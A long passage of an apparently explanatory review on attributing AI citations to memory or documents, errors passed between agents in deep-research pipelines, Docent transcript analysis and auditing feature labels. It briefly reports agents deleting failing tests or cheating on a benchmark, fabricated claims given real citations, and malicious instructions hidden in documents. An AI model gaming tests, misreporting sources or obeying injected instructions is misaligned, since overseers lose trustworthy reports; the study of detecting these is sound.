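Genuine passages can also contradict a model's memory, for instance when a page changes after the model is trained. If the model repeats the old figure and cites the updated page, its claim is unsupported, and a competent checker can catch this. Support checks therefore miss reliance on memory only when the memory and the document agree.

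### Removing passages instead

Another family of methods removes text and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. *ContextCite* removes many random combinations of sentences from the input. After each removal, it computes the probability f that the model would still write the original statement, and then it fits a simple equation to the results:

log(f / (1 − f)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_dv_d

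Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was kept and 0 if it was removed, wᵢ is the sentence's influence score, and b is a constant. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

ContextCite is good at finding text that influences an answer. When its developers hid malicious instructions in documents, it ranked those instructions as the most influential text more than 95% of the time. The developers also expected that when a model made a statement from memory, ContextCite would attribute it to no part of the input. Abbas and colleagues tested something close to this on Qwen2.5-7B, and ContextCite's AUROC was 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. Removing one passage at a time gave AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.67 across the six models.

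The likely reason is redundancy. If three passages give the same date, removing one changes little, even if the model relied on all three. A passage can also make the model more likely to give a date it already remembers, without being the source of that date. Unlike substitution, removal never forces the model to choose between two dates.

Removing a document can still show that it influenced the answer when the citations leave it out. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) built a system that separately scores whether the answer is correct, whether it cites the right documents, and whether removing each document changes the output. They ran a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, where answering requires combining several documents and annotators have marked the ones needed. The model answered 53.5% correctly, while its citations scored 71.6% against the marked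 documents, so a system can cite the right documents and still get the answer wrong.

For the third score, ProvenAI regenerates the answer without one document and calculates

influence = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in the citations)

A cited document counts as "used" if its influence is above a threshold and as a "hallucinated citation" if it is below. An uncited document counts as "uncited influential" above the threshold and "low influence" below it. In the one example reported in detail, the question was whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited only the two right documents, but one counted as used and the other as a hallucinated citation. Seven of the eight uncited documents counted as influential.

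The example is weaker than it sounds because removing the "hallucinated" source still changed the output a great deal. The average influence score was 0.97 out of 1, so even the lowest of the ten scores must have been at least about 0.7. The source's score fell below the threshold only because the threshold is normally the median score for that question. The formula also counts rewording as influence, so an answer can get a high score even if its meaning stays the same. Faizan and Alharthi switched off the removal test for the full run because it needs about eleven runs per question, so there is no estimate of how common the pattern is. Keeping the three scores separate is still sensible, because a perfect citation score then can't hide the result of the removal test.

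### Comparing answers with and without the documents

The detectors that did best in the comparison by Abbas and colleagues use only the model's next-token probabilities at the disputed number, computed with and without the retrieved passages. One version uses entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. If the model is already confident without the passages, adding them reduces the entropy only slightly, which suggests that the number came from memory. A large drop suggests that the passages supplied it.

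The average AUROC was about 0.79, while similar comparisons over a whole sentence, where the disputed number is only one token among many, scored 0.67 to 0.70. Measurements taken only with the passages present were no better than chance on five of the six models, and the useful information came from what the model would have predicted without the passages.

The method's main weakness is that it detects whether a model could have produced a fact from memory, but a model that could do so may still take the fact from the retrieved document. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any documents for 220 claims, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of them. Among these 220 claims, the AUROC fell to 0.65. The published scores also assume that the detector is told which number to examine. When it had to scan every number in the answer, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to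 0.67.

Even an AUROC of 0.79 produces mostly false alarms when few claims come from memory. Suppose a system writes 1,000 cited claims, of which 82 come from memory, as in Qwen2.5-7B's results. A detector of this quality might catch 60% of them and wrongly flag 20% of the rest:

- Correct flags: 0.60 × 82 ≈ 49
- False flags: 0.20 × 918 ≈ 184
- Precision, the share of flags that are correct: 49 / 233 ≈ 21%

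Without the detector, 918 claims are correctly presented as coming from the passages. If each flagged claim is labeled as coming from memory, the detector corrects the stated source of 49 claims but makes it wrong for 184, so the number with a correct source falls to 783.

If missing a from-memory claim is c times as bad as a false flag, flagging helps only when precision exceeds 1/(1 + c). If the two errors are equally bad, more than half the flags must be correct, and the best precision in the experiments was 45%. At 21% precision, a miss would have to be almost four times as bad as a false flag. It is reasonable to treat a miss as worse, since a false flag only sends someone to check a sound citation. But the largest improvement that Abbas and colleagues found, 46% for Qwen2.5-14B, required treating a miss as five times as bad and flagging 35% of claims.

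The same detector could still help an auditor decide what to check first. In the example, 21% of flagged claims come from memory, compared with 8% of all claims, so checking a flagged claim is more than twice as likely to find one from memory as checking a claim at random. That is a reason to use the score to choose which claims to audit, but not to show it to readers.

### Signals inside the model

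The model's internal activations might show more than its output probabilities. When van Dort and Heuss copied activations between runs of Llama-3.1-8B, a method called activation patching, they scored each component by how far it shifted the model's preference for an opening citation bracket over a full stop. The score is relative to the gap between the run with a relevant document and the run with an irrelevant one:

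score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

A score of 1 means that the copied values fully restored the preference for citing. No single component did this, and the most helpful ones typically restored 10% to 30%. Disrupting one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, removed more than 60% of the preference. Citing seems to be easier to disrupt than to produce because it needs many components to work together.

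The researchers then adjusted these components. Multiplying the output of those that favour citing by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected whether the answers were correct. Turning down the components that citing depends on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On HotpotQA, amplification raised the share of answers that cited exactly the required documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. A developer could therefore improve a model's citation scores without making its answers depend more on the documents. However, citing and answering may not be fully separate, because the share of correct answers on HotpotQA also rose, from 55% to 64%.

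*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) used internal signals to detect citations that do not support their claims. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.74 on Llama-3.1-8B, but only a third of its flags were correct, even though nearly one citation in five was unsupported. Because it tests for support, it would not flag a correct citation that the model never used. The paper also found stronger activity in the layers associated with stored knowledge when citations were correct. The researchers interpret this as memory confirming what the document says, but the same pattern could arise if the model remembered the fact and then found a page that matched.

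Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's activations whether it was recalling a name or reading it. To give each example only one source, they removed the name from the text if the model already knew it and left it in otherwise. The best probes scored up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect, while classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.68. On a separate set of questions where the text contradicted the model's memory, a probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 without retraining. This suggests that activations contain information about the source even when the document is present, whereas the output probabilities tested by Abbas and colleagues mostly did not.

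The probe has not solved the problem of distinguishing what a model knows from what it uses to answer. When both memory and text could supply the answer, the probe attributed 87% of answers to the text, so Brink and colleagues conclude that it does more than detect whether the model knows a fact. But it may partly respond to the answer's presence in the text, because its score fell to 0.72 when they placed the correct answer in an unrelated paragraph. In ordinary retrieval, the model often knows an answer that is also in the text. The training examples deliberately exclude such cases, so there are no independent labels to check the 87% against.

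## Research pipelines in which one model's cited notes become the next model's source

In the cases so far, the citing model could read the documents it cited. In a deep research system, which searches the web and writes a long report with citations, the model that writes the report often relies mostly on notes from other models, and those notes have their own citations. A model can garble the claim, the citation or both each time notes are passed on.

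Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such errors to the agents that introduced them. They studied Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open-source systems on a benchmark called DeepResearch Bench. All three divide the work among similar roles:

- A searcher condenses the pages that a search engine returns into verbatim snippets or a written summary.
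- A researcher turns the searcher's output into notes with citations.
- An orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report.

MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts chapters for the orchestrator to edit. AI-Q runs its orchestrator on GPT-5.2 and its researcher on a much smaller open model. Its written search summaries come from Tavily, a commercial search service.

### Testing an agent against its own input

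A low citation recall score shows that something went wrong in a report, but not where. Hirsch and colleagues therefore compare each sentence with what its author received, on the assumption that this input was true and correctly cited. An LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, works through five steps:

1. It looks for passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the sentence counts as a hallucination.
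2. It works out which citations belong to each passage.
3. It sets aside the passages without citations. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
4. It finds the citations of the sentence itself. If there are none, the agent dropped them.
5. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence. If these don't support it, the sentence has insufficient citations.

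A model can restate a claim from its notes correctly and still drop the citation. In one case, AI-Q's orchestrator correctly paraphrased a note on Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders but left out the link, so a reader has no source to open.

In this test, a hallucination is a claim that the agent's input does not support, even if the claim is true. For example, AI-Q's orchestrator described a Japanese study of what consumers will pay for food safety and added details that none of its inputs contained. The cited page discusses some of these details, which suggests that the model already knew the subject. The test can therefore catch some claims from memory that a check against the cited page would accept, but like other support checks, it misses those that agree with the input.

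Human annotators labelled 50 AI-Q sentences, and the judge gave the same label for 76% of them, so only large differences between agents are informative.

### Which agent makes the mistakes

The researchers ran each system on 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question. Separately, they took each sentence in the final reports whose citations did not support it and traced it to an agent.

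| System | Agent | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors traced to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher (summaries) | 0.9% | 0% |
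| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher (summaries) | 14.9% | 0% |

Agents that handled one page at a time did best. MS-Agent's searcher summarizes single pages and almost never made mistakes, while AI-Q's summaries combine several pages. Verbatim snippets were also reliable, and only 3.8% of AI-Q's snippets and 6.4% of MS-Agent's had problems.

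Hallucinations made up 79% of the mistakes by AI-Q's researcher but only 31% of those by its orchestrator, whose mistakes were mostly mishandled citations. TrajectoryKit uses one small model in every role, and 95% of the errors in its final reports were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that doesn't give it. Hirsch and colleagues think the strength of the model explains these differences better than its place in the chain, but they didn't swap models between roles to test this.

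Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q's reports, 28.5% for MS-Agent's and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit's. MS-Agent's score partly reflects its citation format. Its agents cite one another's notes by codes such as "02e74b", and some of these codes end up in the final report. Readers can't open the notes these codes refer to, so the researchers ignored the codes.

The right-hand column of the table probably understates how much the early agents contribute to errors. Tracing starts with the orchestrator. If its sentence fails the test, the tracing attributes the error to the orchestrator and stops. It continues back to the agent that supplied the sentence only if the sentence passes. When an orchestrator drops the citation from a claim that a researcher invented, the tracing therefore never reaches the invention. MS-Agent's researcher erred in nearly half of its sampled sentences, yet the tracing attributed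 no errors to it. Some of its bad notes may have gone unused, but its mistakes could also have caused later ones.

The study then tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One told the orchestrator not to use information without citations, and the other replaced the researcher models' notes with snippets from the pages those notes cited. Each raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points, from 64.5% to just under 70%, without lowering the quality score. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 91.0% with the instruction and to 94.1% with the snippets. The recall gains are only slightly larger than the standard errors of the scores, so their true size is uncertain.

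### A fabricated claim with real addresses

One of the traced errors began in AI-Q's searcher. Its summary correctly stated that the United States Space Force had set up an office to coordinate its work in the region between the Earth and the Moon. The summary also stated that the office would put its tracking data into joint databases and share it with civilian users, but none of the retrieved pages contained that commitment.

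The researcher repeated the claim in its notes and attached two URLs from the searcher, one for an article about the office and one for an article about a test of the Oracle-M satellite. The orchestrator then wrote about plans to put tracking data into shared databases, and cited both articles and a third.

The orchestrator's sentence passes the local test because the researcher's note supports it, and the note passes because the searcher's summary supports it. The claim fails only when someone compares it with the retrieved pages. A reader who follows the citations finds three real articles on the right subject, and LLM judges often accept such pages even when they don't contain the specific claim.

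Few chains were this clean. The tracing attributed 200 errors to AI-Q's orchestrator and 35 to its researcher, which leaves about one for the searcher. But the tracing stops at the last agent that erred, so it can find a searcher's fabrication only if both later agents handled the claim without error.

Rewording can also make a fabrication harder to check. In another AI-Q run, the researcher invented commands for scheduling the size of a cluster on Google's cloud and cited Google's real documentation. The orchestrator reduced them to a general remark about "scheduled bounds on node pools". A reader could have looked up the commands and found that they didn't exist, but the remark is too vague to check easily.

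A citation can also credit one source for a claim that came from another. *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026) reports a review of 33 citations, 20 of which were relayed. In these, the system took at least part of the claim from an intermediate text but credited a different source. The credited source fully supported the claim in two of the 20 cases, partly supported it in seven and did not support it in six. The reviewer did not inspect the other five. Direct citations had full support more often, in six of twelve cases, but five had none. The sample is small and comes from one system. The paper proposes recording the text that supplied the claim, the source that gets the credit and the number of steps between them.

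### Checking each hand-over or the whole chain

Suppose a searcher writes 100 claims, 99 correct and one fabricated. The claims pass through three handovers. At each handover, every claim has a 95% chance of coming through faithfully, independently of the other claims.

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857

About 86 of the 100 claims reach the report unchanged. If a perfect check at each hand-over compares the new text with the previous agent's and restores whatever changed, all 100 arrive exactly as the searcher wrote them, including the fabricated one. The fabricated claim passes every check, and its chance of reaching the report intact rises from 86% to 100%. Comparing the final claims with the original pages would expose it.

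Real agents don't behave this independently. The shares of correct sentences for AI-Q's three agents were 38.0%, 29.2% and 69.1%. Multiplied together, these imply that about 8% of claims would remain correct through all three stages, but AI-Q's reports had a citation recall of 58.7%. The orchestrator doesn't use every note, and it also receives snippets from the cited pages, so a mistake in a note may not reach the report.

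The timing of a check is separate from the evidence it uses. Singh and Pawar found that checking at every hand-over removed far more planted errors than checking once at the end. Their checks compared figures with reference values, not with the previous agent's text, so a fabrication at the first step would have failed the check. The first check caught 75.4% of the planted errors and all three together caught 76.9%, so repeating the check added little. If the checks had missed errors independently, together they would have caught about 89%, but they mostly caught the same ones.

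Another approach is to send the evidence along with the claim. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tested this with claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. When the claims passed as plain text through five different small models, 31.3% still had the same meaning at the end. When each claim was passed in a structured record with its source, evidence and support status, 95.7% did. The added information may not explain the whole difference, because filling in a form leaves less room for rewriting than composing a summary, and the experiment did not separate the two effects. One model kept the complete record in only 64.6% of cases.

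These records preserved unsupported claims, which is useful as long as the claims stay labeled "unsupported". The Space Force claim would have been a harder case because it came with real addresses. Its record would probably have marked it as supported, and later agents would have preserved that mistake.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by going back to the original for each claim. An investigating model examines the record of an agent's run and must cite where in the record the evidence for each claim appears. Software checks simple claims, such as whether a tool call happened or which of two events came first. Other claims go to a separate model call that receives only the claim and the cited material, so the investigator's earlier interpretations can't influence the verdict.

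### When several sources support the same claim

Often several retrieved pages support a claim, and the model cites only some of them. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested whether a page's presentation affects that choice. They had a GPT-5.4 agent answer everyday questions by searching the web, and they saved the complete conversations. From each of 113 conversations, they took two pages that appeared in the same search and supported the same fact.

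Another model rewrote one page of each pair in two versions, one as continuous prose and one with headings, short paragraphs, and lists or a table. Both had the same facts and similar lengths. The researchers put each version back into the saved conversation, tried the pair in both orders, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite only the final answer.

The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer on average, with no reliable change in the answer's total number of citations. In one pair about passport rules, the page got no citations as prose and three or four as structured text, although the facts were the same. Structured pages were cited at least once 4.5 percentage points more often, but the confidence interval (−1.4 to 10.4) includes zero, so this result is inconclusive.

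The two versions also differed in wording, so layout alone may not be the cause. When the researchers kept the prose version's wording and only put each sentence on its own line in a list, the page's chance of being cited rose by 6.7 points across all pairs, but it fell both times in a subset that they ran twice.

A page's position in the search results had less effect on whether the agent cited it than the raw citation rates suggest. The agent cited 85% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a search and 43% of those that first appeared in fifth place, but search engines put better pages first. Swapping the positions of the two pages in a pair changed the citation rate by 7.9 percentage points in the main experiment and did not change it in a second set of 56 pairs.

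The experiment had a single agent, but research pipelines often reformat their sources. A searcher that returns one page as a list and another as a paragraph could change how much credit each page gets in the report. Citations also vary by chance. When the researchers regenerated the answers from identical input, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite the page changed. If a report leaves out a relevant source, an auditor can't tell from one run whether the system rated it less reliable.

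### Docent: models that read other models' readings

In Docent, a tool from the AI research organization Transluce, the original source is usually the transcript of an agent's run. People use Docent to find out, for instance, why an agent fails at certain tasks. Models read the transcripts because a single one can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce.

Docent organizes this work in Analysis Plans, which Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) presents as a response to mistakes that are not visible in the final output. A coding agent analysing transcripts might parse the data wrongly or pick examples that suit its story, and its conclusions would look the same as if it had done neither. A plan therefore lets users inspect every step. Query steps select, filter or group data with a restricted form of the database language SQL. Reading steps give the selected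 data to a language model with a prompt.

Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the documentation for the feature, includes an example with four steps:

1. A query selects 100 transcripts.
2. A reading step gives each transcript to GPT-5.4-mini in a separate call and asks for one or two sentences on the agent's mistakes.
3. A query gathers the 100 summaries into one row of a table.
4. A reading step gives that row to GPT-5.5 in a single call and asks it to sort the mistakes into five to ten categories.

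Each row of a query's result produces one model call, so the summaries must be in a single row before a model can compare them. Docent determines the order of the steps from their references to one another. A person can read the prompts and approve the reading steps before they run, or let Docent approve them automatically.

A reading step can cite specific passages in its input. According to Transluce's *Reading Steps*, messages keep their original numbers even when the model receives only part of a transcript, so a citation still leads to the right message in the full transcript. But a step can cite only items passed directly into it, not items that earlier steps cited. In the *Reading Steps* example, the model that creates the categories never receives a transcript, so it can cite only summaries.

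Suppose the final step reports that agents often delete failing tests. To check this, a person has to open the category, then one of the summaries it cites, then the transcript behind that summary. If the summary has its own citation, that citation leads to the relevant message. Otherwise, the person has to find the transcript through the plan's earlier steps, where transcript IDs appear as links if the query includes them, and then search it for the message. Transluce calls the plan the user's "audit trail."

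Stopping at the summary would repeat the Space Force error. If the agent only renamed a test file but the summary says it deleted one, the category matches the summary and the citation leads to a sentence that supports it, so the mistake is visible only in the transcript.

If the final step received all the transcripts, it could cite them directly, but 100 transcripts of 200,000 tokens each total 20 million tokens. Transluce recommends summaries for large collections for this reason. Reading steps also accept parts of transcripts, so a plan could pass along each summary with the few messages it relies on. The final model could then cite those messages, but it would still depend on the earlier step to choose the right ones.

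Following citations won't reveal a mistake that the summaries left out. Someone looking for omissions has to read a sample of transcripts from the first step, cited or not, and check which transcripts the query excluded. When Transluce demonstrated the tool by looking for cheating on a software benchmark, the query selected 200 runs that had solved their tasks, so the results don't cover cheating in runs that failed.

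Running the plan again is a weak check. Transluce designed Docent to reuse stored results for any step whose inputs and settings have not changed, so it returns the same summary without having the model reread the transcript. To find out whether another reading would support the same summary, the auditor has to change the step, for example by assigning it to a different model.

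## Feature labels and the activation examples behind them

Feature labels resemble the summaries in a Docent plan. A model reads a feature's activation examples (text excerpts on which the feature is active) and summarizes them in a short phrase that other models use.

A feature can be a single neuron, but neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction counts as one feature, and a dictionary can hold tens of thousands of them, far more than people could label by hand. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations.

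### How a feature gets its label

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted a detector of AI-written text whose decisions people could inspect, so they needed an accurate description of each feature it used. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. Software runs the model on a collection of documents and records the feature's highest activation in each.
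2. It sorts the documents into bins from weak to strong activation, adds a bin of inactive ones and samples from all the bins.
3. It cuts each document to a snippet around the most active word and marks every word whose activation exceeds 10% of the feature's maximum.
4. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reads snippets from ten documents and writes a description of at most 20 words.
5. The same model receives only the description and 50 documents, and predicts the bin of each. The label's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true bins.

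Other studies use other scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes detection, in which the scoring model decides which excerpts activate the feature, and fuzzing, in which it decides whether the marks are on the right words. In simulation, it predicts how active the feature is on each text. *NeuronScope* (2026) defines the simulation score of an explanation E on held-out texts D as

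Score(E, D) = Corr(â, a)

where a lists the true activations, â lists the predicted ones and Corr is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. All these scores measure support, meaning how well the label fits the feature's activity, and all of them depend on which excerpts go into the test.

### The first labels and a stricter test

In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach by having GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. More than 1,000 labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), the average score was about 0.15, and GPT-4 wrote each label from only the five text excerpts that activated the neuron most.

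Even the highest-scoring of these labels did badly in a stricter test. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label, put them into sentences and checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the label. On average, 64% of the text that fit a label activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the text that activated the neuron fit its label (recall). One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not Thursday. It also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

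The original scores missed such errors because they came from only ten excerpts per neuron, five from those that activated it most strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The test can reveal this error only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

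Their test is also strict in that it counts any activation above zero, while OpenAI took a high score to mean only that a label explained most of a neuron's strongest activity. Recall may therefore be low partly because the test includes weak activity that the labels were never meant to cover, but the low precision is harder to explain this way.

Researchers have since changed both the evidence and the tests. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that labels scored significantly better when they were written from excerpts across the whole range of activation rather than only the top. Bills and colleagues had found the opposite, probably because half of their test excerpts came from the top, which favours labels written from top excerpts. The detection score rose only from 0.71 with 10 excerpts to 0.74 with 40, then levelled off.

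*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the test harder by adding near misses, which are excerpts where the labeled feature is inactive but a similar one is active. It also has two models write labels and score each other's.

### One label, four scores

The effect of these choices is easiest to see in an invented example. A feature has the label "names of months" and this stored record:

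| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Model M, layer 19, dictionary D, feature 20417 |
| Strong excerpts | "Return the form by «March» 31"; "Applications close in «October»" |
| Weak excerpts | "The fee goes up in «June»"; "Pay before the end of the «quarter»" |
| Inactive near misses | "They married in May 1840"; "My sister April lives nearby" |

The excerpts suggest that feature 20417 responds more to deadlines than to months. Its identifier must include the dictionary, because the number 20417 would refer to a different feature in a newly trained dictionary.

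An auditor tests the label on 200 held-out excerpts. The feature is active on 40 of them, 10 strongly and 30 weakly. A month appears in all 10 strong excerpts, in 12 of the weak ones and in 10 of the 160 inactive ones. The label therefore fits 32 excerpts, and the feature is active on 22 of those:

- Precision: 22 / 32 ≈ 69%
- Recall: 22 / 40 = 55%

A smaller test on some of the same excerpts can give a very different result:

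| Excerpts in the test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 strong, 10 inactive without a month | 10/10 = 100% | 10/10 = 100% |
| All 40 active, 10 inactive without a month | 22/22 = 100% | 22/40 = 55% |
| 10 strong, 10 near misses | 10/20 = 50% | 10/10 = 100% |
| All 200 | 22/32 = 69% | 22/40 = 55% |

If the test includes only the strongest excerpts, the label looks perfect. Adding weak excerpts reveals activity that the label doesn't cover, and near misses show that it is too broad. Precision also depends on how many near misses the test contains, so it can't be compared between tests with different mixtures of excerpts.

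### SAE-Audit: testing names before a model uses them

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) tests each label before passing it to another model. The system predicts clinical trial outcomes, such as whether a trial will finish or stop early. Its features come from a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

To name a feature, the model deepseek-v4-flash reads six passages on which it is active and six on which it is not, all from the rules on who may join a trial, and proposes two names. In a separate call, the same model sees only the names and twelve new passages, six active and six inactive, and picks those that fit each name. Shen scores the result with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

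MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of active passages the model picked, and FN is the number it missed. FP is the number of inactive passages it picked, and TN is the number it left out. A perfect result scores 1, and guessing scores 0 on average. A name passes at 0.7 or above, so it passes if the model misses two active passages (0.71) but fails if the model misses one and wrongly picks an inactive one (0.67).

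Of 11,082 named features, 1,772 (16%) passed, and 181 of those had no errors. Each name was tested on only twelve passages, so a name would pass about 40% of the time even if the model had just an 80% chance of judging each passage correctly. Shen also used the same twelve passages to choose the better of the two names and to score it, which favours names that did well by chance. Some of the 1,772 names therefore probably fit less well than their scores suggest.

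A second experiment avoided this by using separate sets of trials to write, choose and score the names, with ten active and ten inactive passages for scoring. It compared SAE features with neurons and with random directions in the same layer. The standard test used the passages on which each feature was most active, and the harder test drew passages evenly from weak to strong. These are the shares of names that passed for the features used to predict trial completion:

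| Type of feature | Features named | Standard test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 162 | 46% | 25% |
| Neurons | 92 | 25% | 7% |
| Random directions | 162 | 20% | 4% |

One in five random directions passed the standard test, although nobody trained them to represent anything. Passing on the strongest passages is therefore weak evidence that a feature has one clear meaning. The harder test separates the groups better, but it changes only the active passages, so without near misses it may still pass names that are slightly too broad. The groups ranked similarly for features that predict a trial's size, but with only 28 neurons available, the harder test could not reliably separate SAE features (16%) from neurons (7%).

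The "neurons" in this comparison are the 4,096 individual numbers in the layer's activation, so Shen's result doesn't show that the neurons inside the model's feed-forward blocks are hard to label. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied feed-forward neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found them as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing how a model computes an answer.

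One score failed to separate SAE features from neurons and random directions. A model writes passages that fit a feature's name, and the score is the share of them on which the feature is active above half of its maximum on example passages. Neurons and random directions did well because they are active on almost any text. Even on passages written for a different feature's name, they scored 36% to 66%, while SAE features scored 2% to 4%. Shen instead reports the chance that a feature is more active on a passage written for its own name than on one written for another. By that measure, SAE features scored 0.76 on the completion task, random directions 0.71 and neurons 0.68.

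The order is the same when measured against labels written by experts, which don't rely on a model's judgement. People had annotated a collection of trials with 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy. SAE features detected 58 of these attributes with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.5, while random directions detected 19 and neurons detected 5.

#### What the next model does with the names

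For a new trial, SAE-Audit lists the verified concepts found in its protocol and how past trials with each concept tended to end. This list raised deepseek-v4-flash's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy over the two outcomes) on trial completion from 61.0% to 71.2%. When Shen reversed the direction of every line in the list, accuracy fell 18.2 points below its original level, so the model often followed the list even when the list was wrong. Giving the model the concepts' names and descriptions without the outcome statistics didn't help.

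The list comes from a simple statistical model that adds up a weight for each concept. To explain a prediction, the model also outputs, verbatim, the passage of the protocol on which each concept is most active. For predictions of trial completion, deleting these passages changed the prediction 2.6 times as much as deleting random ones.

The quotations do not always support the concept names. In the explanation for a rectal cancer trial, the concept "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites" is linked to the passage "Limited legal capacity or legal incapacity". The passage is real and activated a feature that affected the prediction, but it has nothing to do with the concept's name. In a post-rationalised citation, by contrast, the source supports the claim but did not produce it.

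### Labels in attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram showing which features influence one another and the next word when a model processes a particular prompt. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph might show features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which then lead to "Austin". Researchers make a graph readable by sorting its features into named groups, which can take one to two hours.

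In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to annotate each graph for about 3 to 61 cents. To label a feature, the model receives five excerpts with marked words, the output words that the feature most promotes and suppresses, and the graph's prompt. In later steps, it sorts the features into groups using the labels, the prompt and the three most likely next words. It receives no excerpts in these steps, so a mistake in a label carries over into the groups.

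A label can also describe its excerpts correctly and still explain little. One feature in the Dallas graph is labeled "capital (economics)", and its excerpts are about loans and capital markets. But the feature was active on a question about a state capital, and the excerpts don't show what role it played there.

Patel and colleagues compared the model's groups with those people had made for 15 graphs. In one test, a model was given a description of a group and had to pick the one feature label out of ten that belonged to the group. In the other, it had to pick the five excerpts out of ten that belonged to the group.

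| Groups made by | Correct label found | Correct excerpts found |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |

GPT-5 mini's groups have a large advantage over people's when the test uses labels, partly because GPT-5 mini formed its groups from such labels, while people also consider a feature's place in the graph. The advantage nearly disappears when the test uses the excerpts instead. Both tests measure whether a group is coherent, but a coherent group can still misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

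A test on 100 questions like the Dallas one comes closer to checking this. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of them. GPT-5 mini could have worked out "Texas" from the prompt, although it was instructed to take group names only from the labels, so Patel and colleagues also changed the features themselves. Switching off the intermediate group lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling its activity raised it, which shows that these groups influenced the answer regardless of where their names came from.

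The researchers then annotated graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia and had another model, GPT-5.4, rate how interesting each graph's structure was, based on the group names and some of the labels. People reviewed the ten graphs selected using these ratings and found two of them interesting. In one, features related to rivers were active after "the highway begins to follow the North", before the model wrote "Fork". The review can show whether the ten were worth selecting, but not whether interesting graphs were missed among the other 990.

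### Checking a label against its excerpts

An auditor can use the stored excerpts to check whether a label fits the marked words, including those in excerpts that activate the feature only weakly, and whether it also fits similar excerpts that don't activate it. Someone who can run the model can also write new sentences and see which ones activate the feature. This would be a quick way to test whether a feature labeled "names of months" should have been labeled "deadlines".

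The record should also state how much text the labelling model was given. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page describes a method that gives the model 24 tokens around the point of highest activation. If a feature depends on earlier text, its label could be misleading, and an auditor who reads the same short excerpts would have no reason to doubt it.

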